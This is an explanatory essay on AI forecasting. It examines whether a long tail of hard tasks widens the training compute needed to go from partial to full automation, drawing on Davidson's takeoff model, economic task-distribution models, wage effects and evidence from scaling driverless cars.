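# Whether a long tail of hard tasks widens the compute needed to finish automating the economy

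## The compute gap between partly and fully automating work

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, the compute gap is how many times more computation it would take to train AI that could do all the tasks in the economy than to train AI that could do a fifth of them. Full automation could follow partial automation within a year or two if the gap is small, or well over a decade later if it is very large. One reason to expect a large gap is that work may have a long tail, a small share of tasks that are far harder for machines than the rest. Candidates include years-long projects, original research, judgment that experts cannot put into words, and skilled manual work.

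### Training compute and effective compute

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until it performs well on a large body of examples. Training compute is the computation used to build the model this way. It excludes inference compute, which is used each time the model works on a task. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on AI, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

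Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The training compute of frontier language models has grown by about four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It grows about fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, each year.

A count of FLOP leaves out the quality of the algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a FLOP in 2025 achieves more than a FLOP did in 2020. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines it this way and uses 2020 algorithms as the baseline. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves what ten achieved with 2020 algorithms, then a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷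 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's figures for the compute an ability requires are all in this unit.

### Davidson's question and its terms

Tom Davidson wrote this work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, extending Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors report. Her report used comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI capable of transforming the economy. Davidson used that estimate as his endpoint and added a starting point, AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. He then asked how much more effective compute lies between the two. He called this difference the effective FLOP gap, which is the compute gap described in the opening paragraph.

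The percentages depend on definitions in the full version of Davidson's study, the *Takeoff speeds report*. He weighted each task by the share of people's total 2020 earnings that came from doing it. If the world's workers earned $50 trillion that year, and $500 billion of it paid for time spent answering customers' emails, that task would have a weight of 1 percent, however easy or hard it is. He used "task" to mean the smallest subtask into which a job divides, so that AI either can do it or cannot.

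AI can "readily" do a task, in Davidson's sense, if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI can take the task on, and if they could finish those changes within a year if they made it a priority. The definition does not require that anyone has made the switch. So 20 percent AI is AI that could readily do tasks that account for 20 percent of wages, and full-automation AI is AI that could readily do tasks that account for about 100 percent.

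A "cognitive task" is any part of the work that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This is broader than office work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding second by second what to do next. The compute gap therefore covers the perception and control that skilled manual work requires, but not the price or dexterity of robot hands. If plumbing can't be fully automated only because good robot hands are missing, Davidson's number will not include that delay.

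Davidson admitted that his choice of a 20 percent threshold was fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and at 50 percent it might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to labour, so a fifth of the work is worth some $10 trillion a year.

Davidson also borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape that slowly floods as AI improves. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents the wages paid for a task, and its height represents the effective compute AI needs to do that task. The compute gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

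### A best guess of four orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess was that full-automation AI needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of 20 percent AI, though he would not have been surprised by a gap of one order of magnitude or of eight. In his central scenario, 20 percent AI takes 10³² FLOP and full-automation AI takes 10³⁶.

Davidson's guess at the size of the gap depends on the compute assumed for full automation. If full automation takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, his estimate falls to two or three orders of magnitude; if it takes 10³⁸ or more, the estimate rises to five or six. The largest training run he knew of in 2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he thought that even a 300-fold increase, to 10²⁷, would not produce AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive work. If full automation takes 10³⁰, the gap can therefore be at most three orders of magnitude.

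These numbers date from 2023 and rest on a judgment that 20 percent AI was still a long way off. Davidson estimated then that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, based on estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the size of the AI market. His estimate of the compute needed for 20 percent AI now looks high. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year after 2020, about the pace he reported, then Grok 4's 2025 training run was worth about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in his units, nearly four orders of magnitude below that estimate. If models of that size can already readily do a fifth of cognitive work, the estimate should be lowered by about that much. The gap would then almost double, to nearly eight orders of magnitude, if full automation still took 10³⁶ FLOP, but it may be no wider than before if full automation also takes less compute than Davidson thought.

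### How long the crossing takes

To turn the gap into years, Davidson divided it by the speed at which effective compute grows:

time to cross = compute gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

with both quantities in orders of magnitude. The growth has three sources, and because the sources multiply one another, their growth rates add: spending on the largest training run, the computation that each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson expected the total to start at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and to slow to about 0.4 once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that they devote to a single run. Taking 0.5 as the average, a gap of four takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years to cross. A gap of one would take two years at that speed, and a gap of eight would take sixteen.

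The eight-year estimate excludes any speedup from AI contributing to its own development. When Davidson let partly automated research improve chips and algorithms, the time fell to about five years in his best-guess scenario. The median across 10,000 simulations, in which he varied all the inputs, was about three years. In his model, if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap takes longer to cross but brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do 20 percent of tasks arrives earlier and starts helping with research earlier.

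Recent evidence points to the gap being crossed faster. Epoch AI reports that physical training compute alone grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in under six years even without better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. One company's results on one kind of text do not convert neatly into effective compute, but they suggest that the older growth rates are too low. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also revised his view of one part of the economy, AI research. He wrote that AI was already much better at this research than he had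 realised and was improving faster, so its full automation was nearer than he had thought.

Most of this concerns how quickly AI development crosses the gap. Effective compute can grow very fast even if the last tasks need far more of it than the first ones, so rapid progress is weak evidence that the gap is narrow.

### The long-tail argument

The case for a wide gap, in the form that appeals to a long tail, needs four premises:

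1. Tasks differ greatly in the effective compute that it takes to train AI to do them.
2. The differences are largest at the top, so that a small share of tasks lies far above all the others.
3. Compute is what the hardest tasks lack. With enough of it, and no other new ingredient, AI would be able to do them.
4. Gains on easy tasks do not carry over to the hard ones. Training that makes a model better at routine work leaves it about as far as before from the top of the range.

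A person can accept some of these and reject others. If tasks vary widely but evenly, with no cluster of extreme cases, the gap could still be wide without a long tail. If the hardest tasks are held up by a lack of data, feedback, or cheap hardware, they may well be automated last, but the delay will depend on how fast people can supply those things, and extra FLOP will do little to shorten it. If general improvements raise performance on all tasks, the training runs that finish off the easy tasks will also bring the hard ones within reach.

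Davidson arranged the argument differently, and most of his evidence concerns the first premise. He started by observing that different tasks are easy for machines and for people, and listed nine factors that affect which tasks AI does relatively well. AI does well when training can use a short horizon (the time a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well), when the task resembles what models meet in their initial training, when demonstrations or human feedback are plentiful, and when developers have chosen to build a specialised system. It also has an advantage when the work rewards memorising a lot of information or paying constant attention, and when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It does worse when skills learned in simulation have to work in the real world, and when the job demands very high reliability, as driving does but drafting an email does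 not.

The list is persuasive, but few of its entries are directly about compute. For example, a lack of demonstrations is a lack of data, and poor transfer from simulation is partly due to flaws in the simulator. These problems widen the compute gap only to the extent that more training compute can compensate for them.

Davidson estimated the differences between domains using Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how OpenAI's GPT models would score on a range of language benchmarks as their training compute grew. With straight trend lines, the first benchmark passed 90 percent with about four orders of magnitude less compute than the last. With S-shaped curves, the difference was about five. Davidson then dropped the benchmark that closely resembled the models' own training task and allowed for a newer, more efficient recipe for scaling up models, which brought his estimate to about three.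 He raised it to five, an increase not based on any measurement, because researchers tend to pick benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, which narrows the spread, and because jobs vary in many more ways than language tests do.

Davidson also compared two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, has 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, has 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, four orders of magnitude less. AlphaStar learned by reinforcement learning, which means acting and receiving rewards. Davidson attributed the extra compute to a longer training horizon, noisier data and a training scheme in which many versions of the system played one another. He reasoned that if language models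 can do some valuable tasks while others need reinforcement learning at a similar model size, the gap should exceed four orders of magnitude, and this might come on top of the spread among the benchmarks. The weak point is that condition, because comparing AlphaStar with GPT-1 doesn't show which paid jobs need reinforcement learning.

Davidson concluded from the differences between domains as a whole that the gap was over three orders of magnitude, with a best guess of five and a plausible upper figure of eight. His overall estimate was four, which also took into account brain size comparisons, the improvement between successive GPT models and the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job.

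In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer argued that Davidson should have kept a higher estimate. The reviewer thought differences between domains were the evidence that matters, because the gap is by definition the distance between the easiest paid task and the hardest. Progress within a single domain, such as the climb from amateur to champion at the board game Go, is weak evidence of that distance. The reviewer also argued that if several methods each give a minimum for the gap, Davidson should use the largest, but he seemed to be averaging them. Adding the AlphaStar difference to the benchmark spread could give more than eight orders of magnitude, provided that somebody would pay for the hardest reinforcement-learning tasks. The objection to averaging seems right to the extent that the figures are minimums, but the hand adjustments make that hard to confirm.

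The same reviewer still saw a good chance that full automation would come much sooner than Davidson's model implied. A new technique like chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, might close the remaining gap in a few years. Davidson's method handles such advances poorly because it treats every improvement in algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute needed.

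None of this independently supports the premise that the hardest tasks lack compute, because Davidson built that premise into his framework. He assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train full-automation AI with 2020 algorithms, and he left data and training environments out of the model. He listed this omission as a limitation and suggested that a fuller treatment might measure a joint gap in compute and data, which developers could cross by adding either. Whether the gap is in compute or data matters for timing because, as he pointed out, the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

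## How the shape of the difficulty distribution sets the width of the gap

Even if Davidson was right that compute is the obstacle to automating the hardest tasks, the width of the gap depends on how compute requirements are distributed across tasks, and above all on how much compute the last few percent require.

The tasks in Davidson's flooding landscape can be ordered by height, from the one that needs the least compute to the one that needs the most. The waterline is then a frontier that moves through this order as compute grows. Korinek and Suh (2024) built an economic model on a similar picture in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can.

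Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than the items in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces, grading problem sets and many other tasks. They argue that new jobs only recombine existing tasks, so they keep the list of tasks fixed. This rules out one reason a tail of hard tasks might persist, that new, harder tasks keep appearing.

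### A tail with no end

In one of their scenarios, the compute that tasks need follows a Pareto distribution, a curve in which a few cases lie far above all the others. The share of tasks that machines can do is

share automated = 1 − i^(−λ)

where i is the compute at the frontier, as a multiple of what the easiest task needs, and λ (lambda) sets how quickly the tail thins out. A smaller λ means a thicker tail. The share still left to people is i^(−λ), so each tenfold cut in the remaining work takes another 1/λ orders of magnitude.

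No one has estimated λ for the compute gap, but a value of 0.5 illustrates the formula. Machines can do 20 percent of tasks when i is about 1.6 and 99 percent when i is 10,000, a ratio of 6,400, or 3.8 orders of magnitude. Reaching 99.9 percent takes an i of one million, which widens the gap to 5.8 orders of magnitude, and no finite amount of compute reaches 100 percent.

For comparison, if the tasks between 20 and 100 percent automation are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, each percentage point requires 0.05 orders of magnitude, including the last one.

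| From 20 percent of tasks to | Pareto tail, λ = 0.5 (orders of magnitude) | Even spread (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 99 percent | 3.8 | 3.95 |
| 99.9 percent | 5.8 | 3.995 |
| 100 percent | never | 4 |

The two curves nearly match at 99 percent but diverge widely after that. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes four years with the Pareto tail, while the entire last percent takes about five weeks with the even spread.

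On a curve with a long tail, the width of the gap depends heavily on what Davidson means by "about 100 percent." His best guess of four orders of magnitude matches the Pareto curve above if the phrase means 99.2 percent. If it means 95 percent, the same curve gives a gap of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Two forecasters could agree on the difficulty of every task in the economy and still report gaps that differ by a factor of a thousand or more, because they chose different percentages as the endpoint. The thickness of the tail matters just as much. With λ at 1, the gap from 20 to 99 percent shrinks to 1.9 orders of magnitude, and with λ at 0.25 it grows to 7.6.

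The table also shows that early progress can be very fast even when the tail is long. The Pareto curve reaches 90 percent after 1.8 orders of magnitude, about half of what the even spread requires. Rapid automation of the first 90 percent of work would therefore not show that the last 10 percent is close.

### A fixed end, and a burst followed by a tail

In Korinek and Suh's other main case, human tasks have a maximum difficulty. In the version they simulate, the share automated is log i ÷ log I_max, where I_max is the compute that the hardest task needs. Tasks are therefore spread evenly across orders of magnitude of compute, as in the right-hand column of the table. They set I_max so that full automation arrives after 20 years in a baseline scenario and after 5 in an aggressive one, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The simulations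 are not evidence for these dates, since the dates are inputs to the model.

A further scenario gives a share ω (omega) of the weight to the bounded distribution and the rest to the Pareto distribution, which produces a burst of automation and then a long tail. In an invented example, 90 percent of the weight is on tasks spread evenly over two orders of magnitude, and 10 percent is on a Pareto tail with λ at 0.25. Going from 20 to 97 percent automation then takes only 1.6 orders of magnitude, but the next two percentage points take another two, and getting from 99 to 99.9 percent takes four more. This mixture fits the long-tail argument best, since it has a large, fairly compact group of tasks and a small group that is far harder.

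### What the shapes imply for wages

Wages in this model depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital (machines, buildings and computers). People earn more than equivalent machines while the tasks that only people can do keep labour scarce. This advantage disappears once the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of the combined units of capital and labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. In an example with these proportions, total wages began to fall when machines could do about 83 percent of tasks, and then dropped by about 85 percent.

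If the distribution is bounded, wages always collapse before full automation, however much people save. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In the mixed scenario, they collapse during the burst but start to rise again around year nine, when enough capital has accumulated to make the remaining human work scarce.

If task difficulty has an endless Pareto tail, wages can rise forever, but only if automation is slow enough. With Korinek and Suh's values for saving, productivity and other parameters, machines must take over less than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that limit, going from 20 to 99 percent of tasks automated takes 24 years. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, wages can keep rising only if that gap spans more than 12 orders of magnitude of compute, three times as many as in Davidson's best guess. With λ at 0.5,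 wages would collapse even though some tasks would always be left for people.

Their "business-as-usual" scenario, in which output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year, is slower still. Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so going from 20 to 99 percent automation would take about 440 years. The scenario resembles the past century of economic growth, but it is hard to reconcile with the current growth of AI compute unless the tail of hard tasks is extraordinarily thick.

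### The automation curve in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. In the simulation, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at a starting value, 10 percent by default, until effective compute reaches a threshold. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, much as Davidson interpolated between his own points, until it reaches 100 percent at a compute level called T.

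Epoch AI took its default value for T, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's biological anchors report, and users can choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. A separate parameter, the FLOP gap fraction, sets the threshold. It is the fraction of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to T, in orders of magnitude, that the climb covers. That run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the default T, so the default fraction of 0.55 gives a climb of about 5.9 orders of magnitude. Measured from 20 percent rather than 10, the gap is about 5.3 orders of magnitude, somewhat wider than Davidson's four.

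Epoch AI says it has "only weak evidence" for the gap fraction. It reasoned that forecasts of substantial automation within a decade, combined with compute growth of five orders of magnitude over that period, would put the threshold near 10^30.5 FLOP. With the default T, the allowed gap fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 correspond to increases in compute of 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude.

In this model, automating each percent of tasks on the slope takes about 0.07 orders of magnitude, or 16 percent, more compute. This is as true of the last percent as of any other, so a wide gap does not come from a long tail. Epoch AI chose the straight line because it is easy to work with, and notes that any other curve could replace it. However, a tail of less than 1 percent would be hard to represent, because the program divides the tasks into 20 slices when it assigns AI labour and 100 when it assigns people.

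GATE also uses a different scale from Korinek and Suh's. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them, while Davidson and Epoch AI rank them by the compute needed to train a model that can. A task can take a lot of compute to learn but little to perform, so the order of the tasks and the width of the gap can differ between the two scales. Korinek and Suh blur this difference by using a chart of training compute to illustrate the advance of their frontier. A value of λ for one scale can't simply be used for the other, and the compute needed to perform tasks can delay automation even after training has succeeded.

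### Whether the hardest task has a finite cost

The argument for a maximum difficulty is that people do every task in the economy with a brain of finite computing capacity, so a machine that used computation about as well would also need only a finite amount. Epoch AI cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. It adds one to two orders of magnitude because brains are efficient, and so sets the compute needed to run the hardest tasks at 10²⁴ FLOP per worker per year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, judged that frontier models were already rapidly approaching the estimated complexity of the brain's networks.

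This is a good argument that there is a maximum amount of compute needed to perform a task. It is weaker for training, because evolution has already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, and a developer may have to use compute to produce an equivalent. Cotra estimated the computation in a person's first 30 years at about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude below the 10³⁶ FLOP in Davidson's central scenario. Both numbers are finite, so knowing that a limit exists hardly narrows down where it is. The gap can also be large even with a limit. If the Pareto curve with λ = 0.5 is cut off at 10⁸ times the compute of the easiest task, machines can eventually do everything, but the gap is still 7.8 orders of magnitude.

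*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that some essential physical tasks would take infinite compute to automate, which stands for constraints such as energy or the need to react in real time. Workers then keep a fixed share of income however much compute there is. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's original model, every task takes a finite amount of compute, and labour's share falls towards zero. The results differ only because of the infinite requirement. If the requirement is very large but finite, Bara's model also ends in full automation, which takes 92 years in a numerical example. That figure deserves little weight, because the example starts with a world computing capacity of 10²² FLOP per year, whereas an estimate that Epoch AI cites puts it at up to 10²² FLOP per second.

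Law and custom could also keep some tasks from being automated. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which societies may choose to leave to people even when machines could do them. They add a second curve for what society permits, which can never lie above the curve for what is technically possible. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation had become feasible. But Korinek and Suh also mention reasons why societies might stop reserving these jobs for people. For instance, leaving verdicts to human judges would become hard to defend if AI judges turned out to be clearly fairer.

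Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, respondents accepted automation for about 30 percent of occupations with current AI, and for 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than a person. The remaining 42 percent covers many more occupations than a few such as priest and judge. The study's abstract, which appears in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), separates worries about performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist however capable the technology becomes. Survey responses don't have the force of law, though, and people may give way once the cheaper service exists.

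Even so, this resistance does not widen the compute gap. If the law requires a court to have a human judge, a larger training run will not let AI take the job. It makes sense to treat such jobs as infinitely difficult in a model of wages, but doing so in a forecast of AI capability would misrepresent a political choice as a shortage of compute.

### Why the last tasks can outweigh their share of wages

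Davidson's wage weights make a leftover 1 percent look negligible. It may not be if tasks complement each other, so that having more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Tasks are complements when σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, while everything else stays the same. Output is multiplied by

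(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With their preferred σ of 0.3, automating cognitive work worth a third of the economy in this way would raise output by less than a fifth. Infinite productivity at 95 percent of all tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6. People would still have to help patients with dementia through the night, rewire old buildings and run kindergarten classes, and the economy could grow no faster than people got better at such tasks. If the remaining share then shrank from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, output would grow by another factor of 2.7. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of these "weak links" have been automated.

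The size of the effect depends heavily on σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, at which infinite productivity in 95 percent of tasks multiplies output by 20. Epoch AI uses a default of about 0.6, which gives a factor of 100. Korinek and colleagues point out that published estimates fall both below and above one, and the bottleneck vanishes if σ is above one.

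Complementarity makes the choice of endpoint more important, though it doesn't change how much compute any task needs. As machines make most things cheap, spending shifts towards whatever they can't do, so tasks that earned 1 percent of wages in 2020 could end up earning a large share. AI that can do 99 percent of tasks by Davidson's weights might then still be far from transforming output. The same shift would give developers a strong reason to spend money on automating the last tasks, which could shorten the time needed to cross a wide gap.

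### Assumed rather than measured

All the distributions in these models are assumptions, because nobody has ranked a representative set of paid tasks by the compute each one requires and fitted a curve to the result. Korinek and Suh chose a Pareto tail because it implies that a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year if compute grows exponentially. Korinek and colleagues specify directly how much work AI affects in each scenario up to 2030, without using a compute scale or assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

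Compute may not be the right scale for measuring how hard a task is to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which tasks differ in how much they benefit from data. Under its assumptions, the economy approaches full automation however unequal the tasks are. When tasks are complements, investment flows towards those with little data, which keeps them from falling permanently behind. A task in such an economy could be among the hardest to automate without being computationally demanding.

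Jones and Tonetti come closest to using evidence, though they rank tasks by how productive machines are relative to people, not by compute. They fitted their curve to US data in which the automated share of tasks rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The shares came from querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They then gave the curve three endings, in which machines eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks always stay with people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the version that continues historical patterns, the three paths of economic growth are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the paths would diverge much sooner, and income in the full-automation case would grow without limit before 2060.

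## Rare situations within a task and hard tasks across the economy

In the models above, the long tail consists of whole tasks. Engineers who build driverless cars use the term for unusual situations within a single task, such as a mattress falling off the truck ahead. A car that copes with almost every mile may still fail in these situations. They can delay automation just as hard tasks can, but more training compute may do much less to end the delay.

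One way to distinguish edge cases from hard tasks is to test the machine on ordinary instances of the work, picked at random. If it usually succeeds and its failures cluster in rare situations, the obstacle is edge cases. If it fails on typical instances, the task itself is too hard for the machine.

Some situations are both rare within a task and hard tasks in their own right. In 1989 an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 destroyed all the hydraulics that moved the plane's control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, for which no procedure existed. Such an emergency is an edge case in a random sample of flights, but a hard task in a sample of emergencies, because the crew had to invent a solution within minutes. Davidson divides jobs into their smallest subtasks, so his definitions would make it a hard task. Its weight would then be almost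 zero, because pilots spend almost no paid time on it, yet an airline might keep a pilot on every flight to handle it.

### What each cut in errors costs

Rare failures can be expensive to remove if error rates fall as a power of training compute:

error rate = k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and α (alpha) sets how quickly errors fall. To make errors ten times rarer, a developer must multiply compute by 10^(1/α), and the next tenfold cut requires multiplying it by the same factor again.

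The compute needed depends heavily on α, as two values chosen only for illustration show. If α is 0.5, each tenfold cut in the error rate takes 100 times more compute. If α is 0.25, it takes 10,000 times more, which is as large as Davidson's best guess for the entire compute gap. Going from one error in 100 to one in 100,000 would take six orders of magnitude more compute in the first case and twelve in the second. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that would take 12 years in the first case and 24 in the second. The arithmetic is the same as for Korinek and Suh's Pareto tail, with situations in place of tasks.

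Compute also can't supply information that a machine never receives. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) ÷ H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the input resolves. A formal proof has a ceiling of 1. Medical diagnosis may fall short until someone orders another test, and creative writing always falls short because readers' tastes differ. No model can exceed the ceiling, however large it is. But a doctor without the test result faces the same limit, so this is an argument against perfect reliability more than against automation. Where people do better because they know something the model doesn't, the remedy is to give the model that information.

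### Scaling results for driving models

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has tested how driving models improve with compute. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. They then had models steer a car through 30-second simulations, and counted a failure if the car collided or travelled much more or much less far than a human driver had. Failures fell with training compute, roughly as a power law that levels off at a constant. The team warned that their compute budgets covered too narrow a range, little more than two orders of magnitude, to establish a law. They suspected that the constant came mainly from limited, repetitive data and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

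These were small training runs. Baniodeh and colleagues' figures imply about 10¹⁸ FLOP for the smallest model and somewhat over 10²⁰ for the largest, which is around a million times less than Grok 4 used. If compute were all that self-driving lacked, Alphabet could buy much more of it. But making the best use of extra compute also required more data. The number of training examples needed grew as C^0.44, where C is training compute. If that pattern held far enough, a million times more compute would require about 440 times as many examples. At equal training compute, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model and learned from correspondingly more data.

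Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) instead varied the amount of training data, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their models predicted where the car would be in three seconds, and the researchers measured how far this was from where the human driver actually went. They estimated that reducing this error by 1 percent would take another 4,000 hours of driving, by 3 percent another 29,000, and by 5 percent another 273,000. A larger image network matched the smaller one's best accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, so a bigger model can make up for some missing data.

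That substitution failed when the models had to drive. In simulated highway tests, the distance a car covered before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once the training set reached 256 hours. A larger planning network did not help either. Naumann and colleagues think this is partly because the competent drivers in the training data rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes. They suggest adding examples of recoveries, or training the model in a simulator where its actions affect what happens next.

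Neither set of results gives an exponent for rare accidents. Lane keeping made up 92 percent of NVIDIA's data, and Waymo's data was mostly driving straight. Average error on such data can keep falling while performance in unusual situations barely changes.

### Ways to handle edge cases

The most direct alternative to a larger model is more data on rare events, but collecting it on the road is slow. A situation that arises once in a million miles would appear about six times in the 5.6 million miles that Waymo used for its scaling study. Choosing data carefully helps. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. Models can also learn from watching other road users. In the Waymo study, ten miles of observing other vehicles taught a model about as much as two or three miles of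 demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers.

Developers can also generate rare events artificially, which does take compute. *OpenLongTail* (2026) adapted an existing video model to produce unusual driving scenes, and training on these scenes improved a driving model's performance in simulations of 53 rare events. Adapting the video model took 32 chips about 96 hours. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed roughly 10²² FLOP in that time, tens of thousands of times less than the largest language-model run. This figure excludes the compute used to train the original video model.

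Other remedies need little or no training compute:

- **Human fallback.** A person takes over when the machine meets something it can't handle. This costs wages, and it works only if the system detects the problem early enough, which is difficult at freeway speed.
- **A restricted operating area.** The company offers the service only where the machine performs well, and people keep the rest of the work.
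- **Redesigned surroundings.** Road crews could broadcast the exact position of every closure, for example, so that cars would not have to infer it from cones. This takes equipment and cooperation between many organisations.

The effect of these remedies on the compute gap depends on Davidson's definitions. Fallback and restricted areas leave some paid work to people, so with them AI can take over work worth nearly, but not quite, 100 percent of a task's wages. Redesign can remove the difficult part altogether, but it must still meet Davidson's one-year limit on such changes, which a warehouse might do but a national road network could not.

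### Driverless cars

In 2007 six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through staged town traffic in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless ride service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the race.

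Expansion took longer still. Waymo (2023) reported in February that year that its cars had driven their first million miles with no one at the wheel. The total passed seven million by December and reached 271 million by mid-2026. This history shows that a working demonstration can precede a large service by well over a decade. It doesn't show what was missing, because computers, sensors, data and training methods all improved over the same years.

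Waymo's cars now have a better safety record than human drivers on the streets where they operate. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, against one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over some 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

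These comparisons cover a restricted version of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets as its benchmark. The record therefore provides little evidence about freeway driving.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that one car had also tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, for the second time that year, though it says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The restriction followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according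 to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

These failures are edge cases by the random-instance test, because the cars handle most freeway miles and failed in a situation that occurs on few of them. The situation was also not new to Waymo's researchers, whose 2025 scaling study used data that included freeways, construction zones and road closures.

Waymo's immediate response used two of the remedies that need no extra compute. It shrank its operating area, which had included freeways in five of its 13 markets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. A larger model might still be part of the lasting fix, since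 simulated failures fell as compute increased in Waymo's own study.

### Easy questions, answered every time

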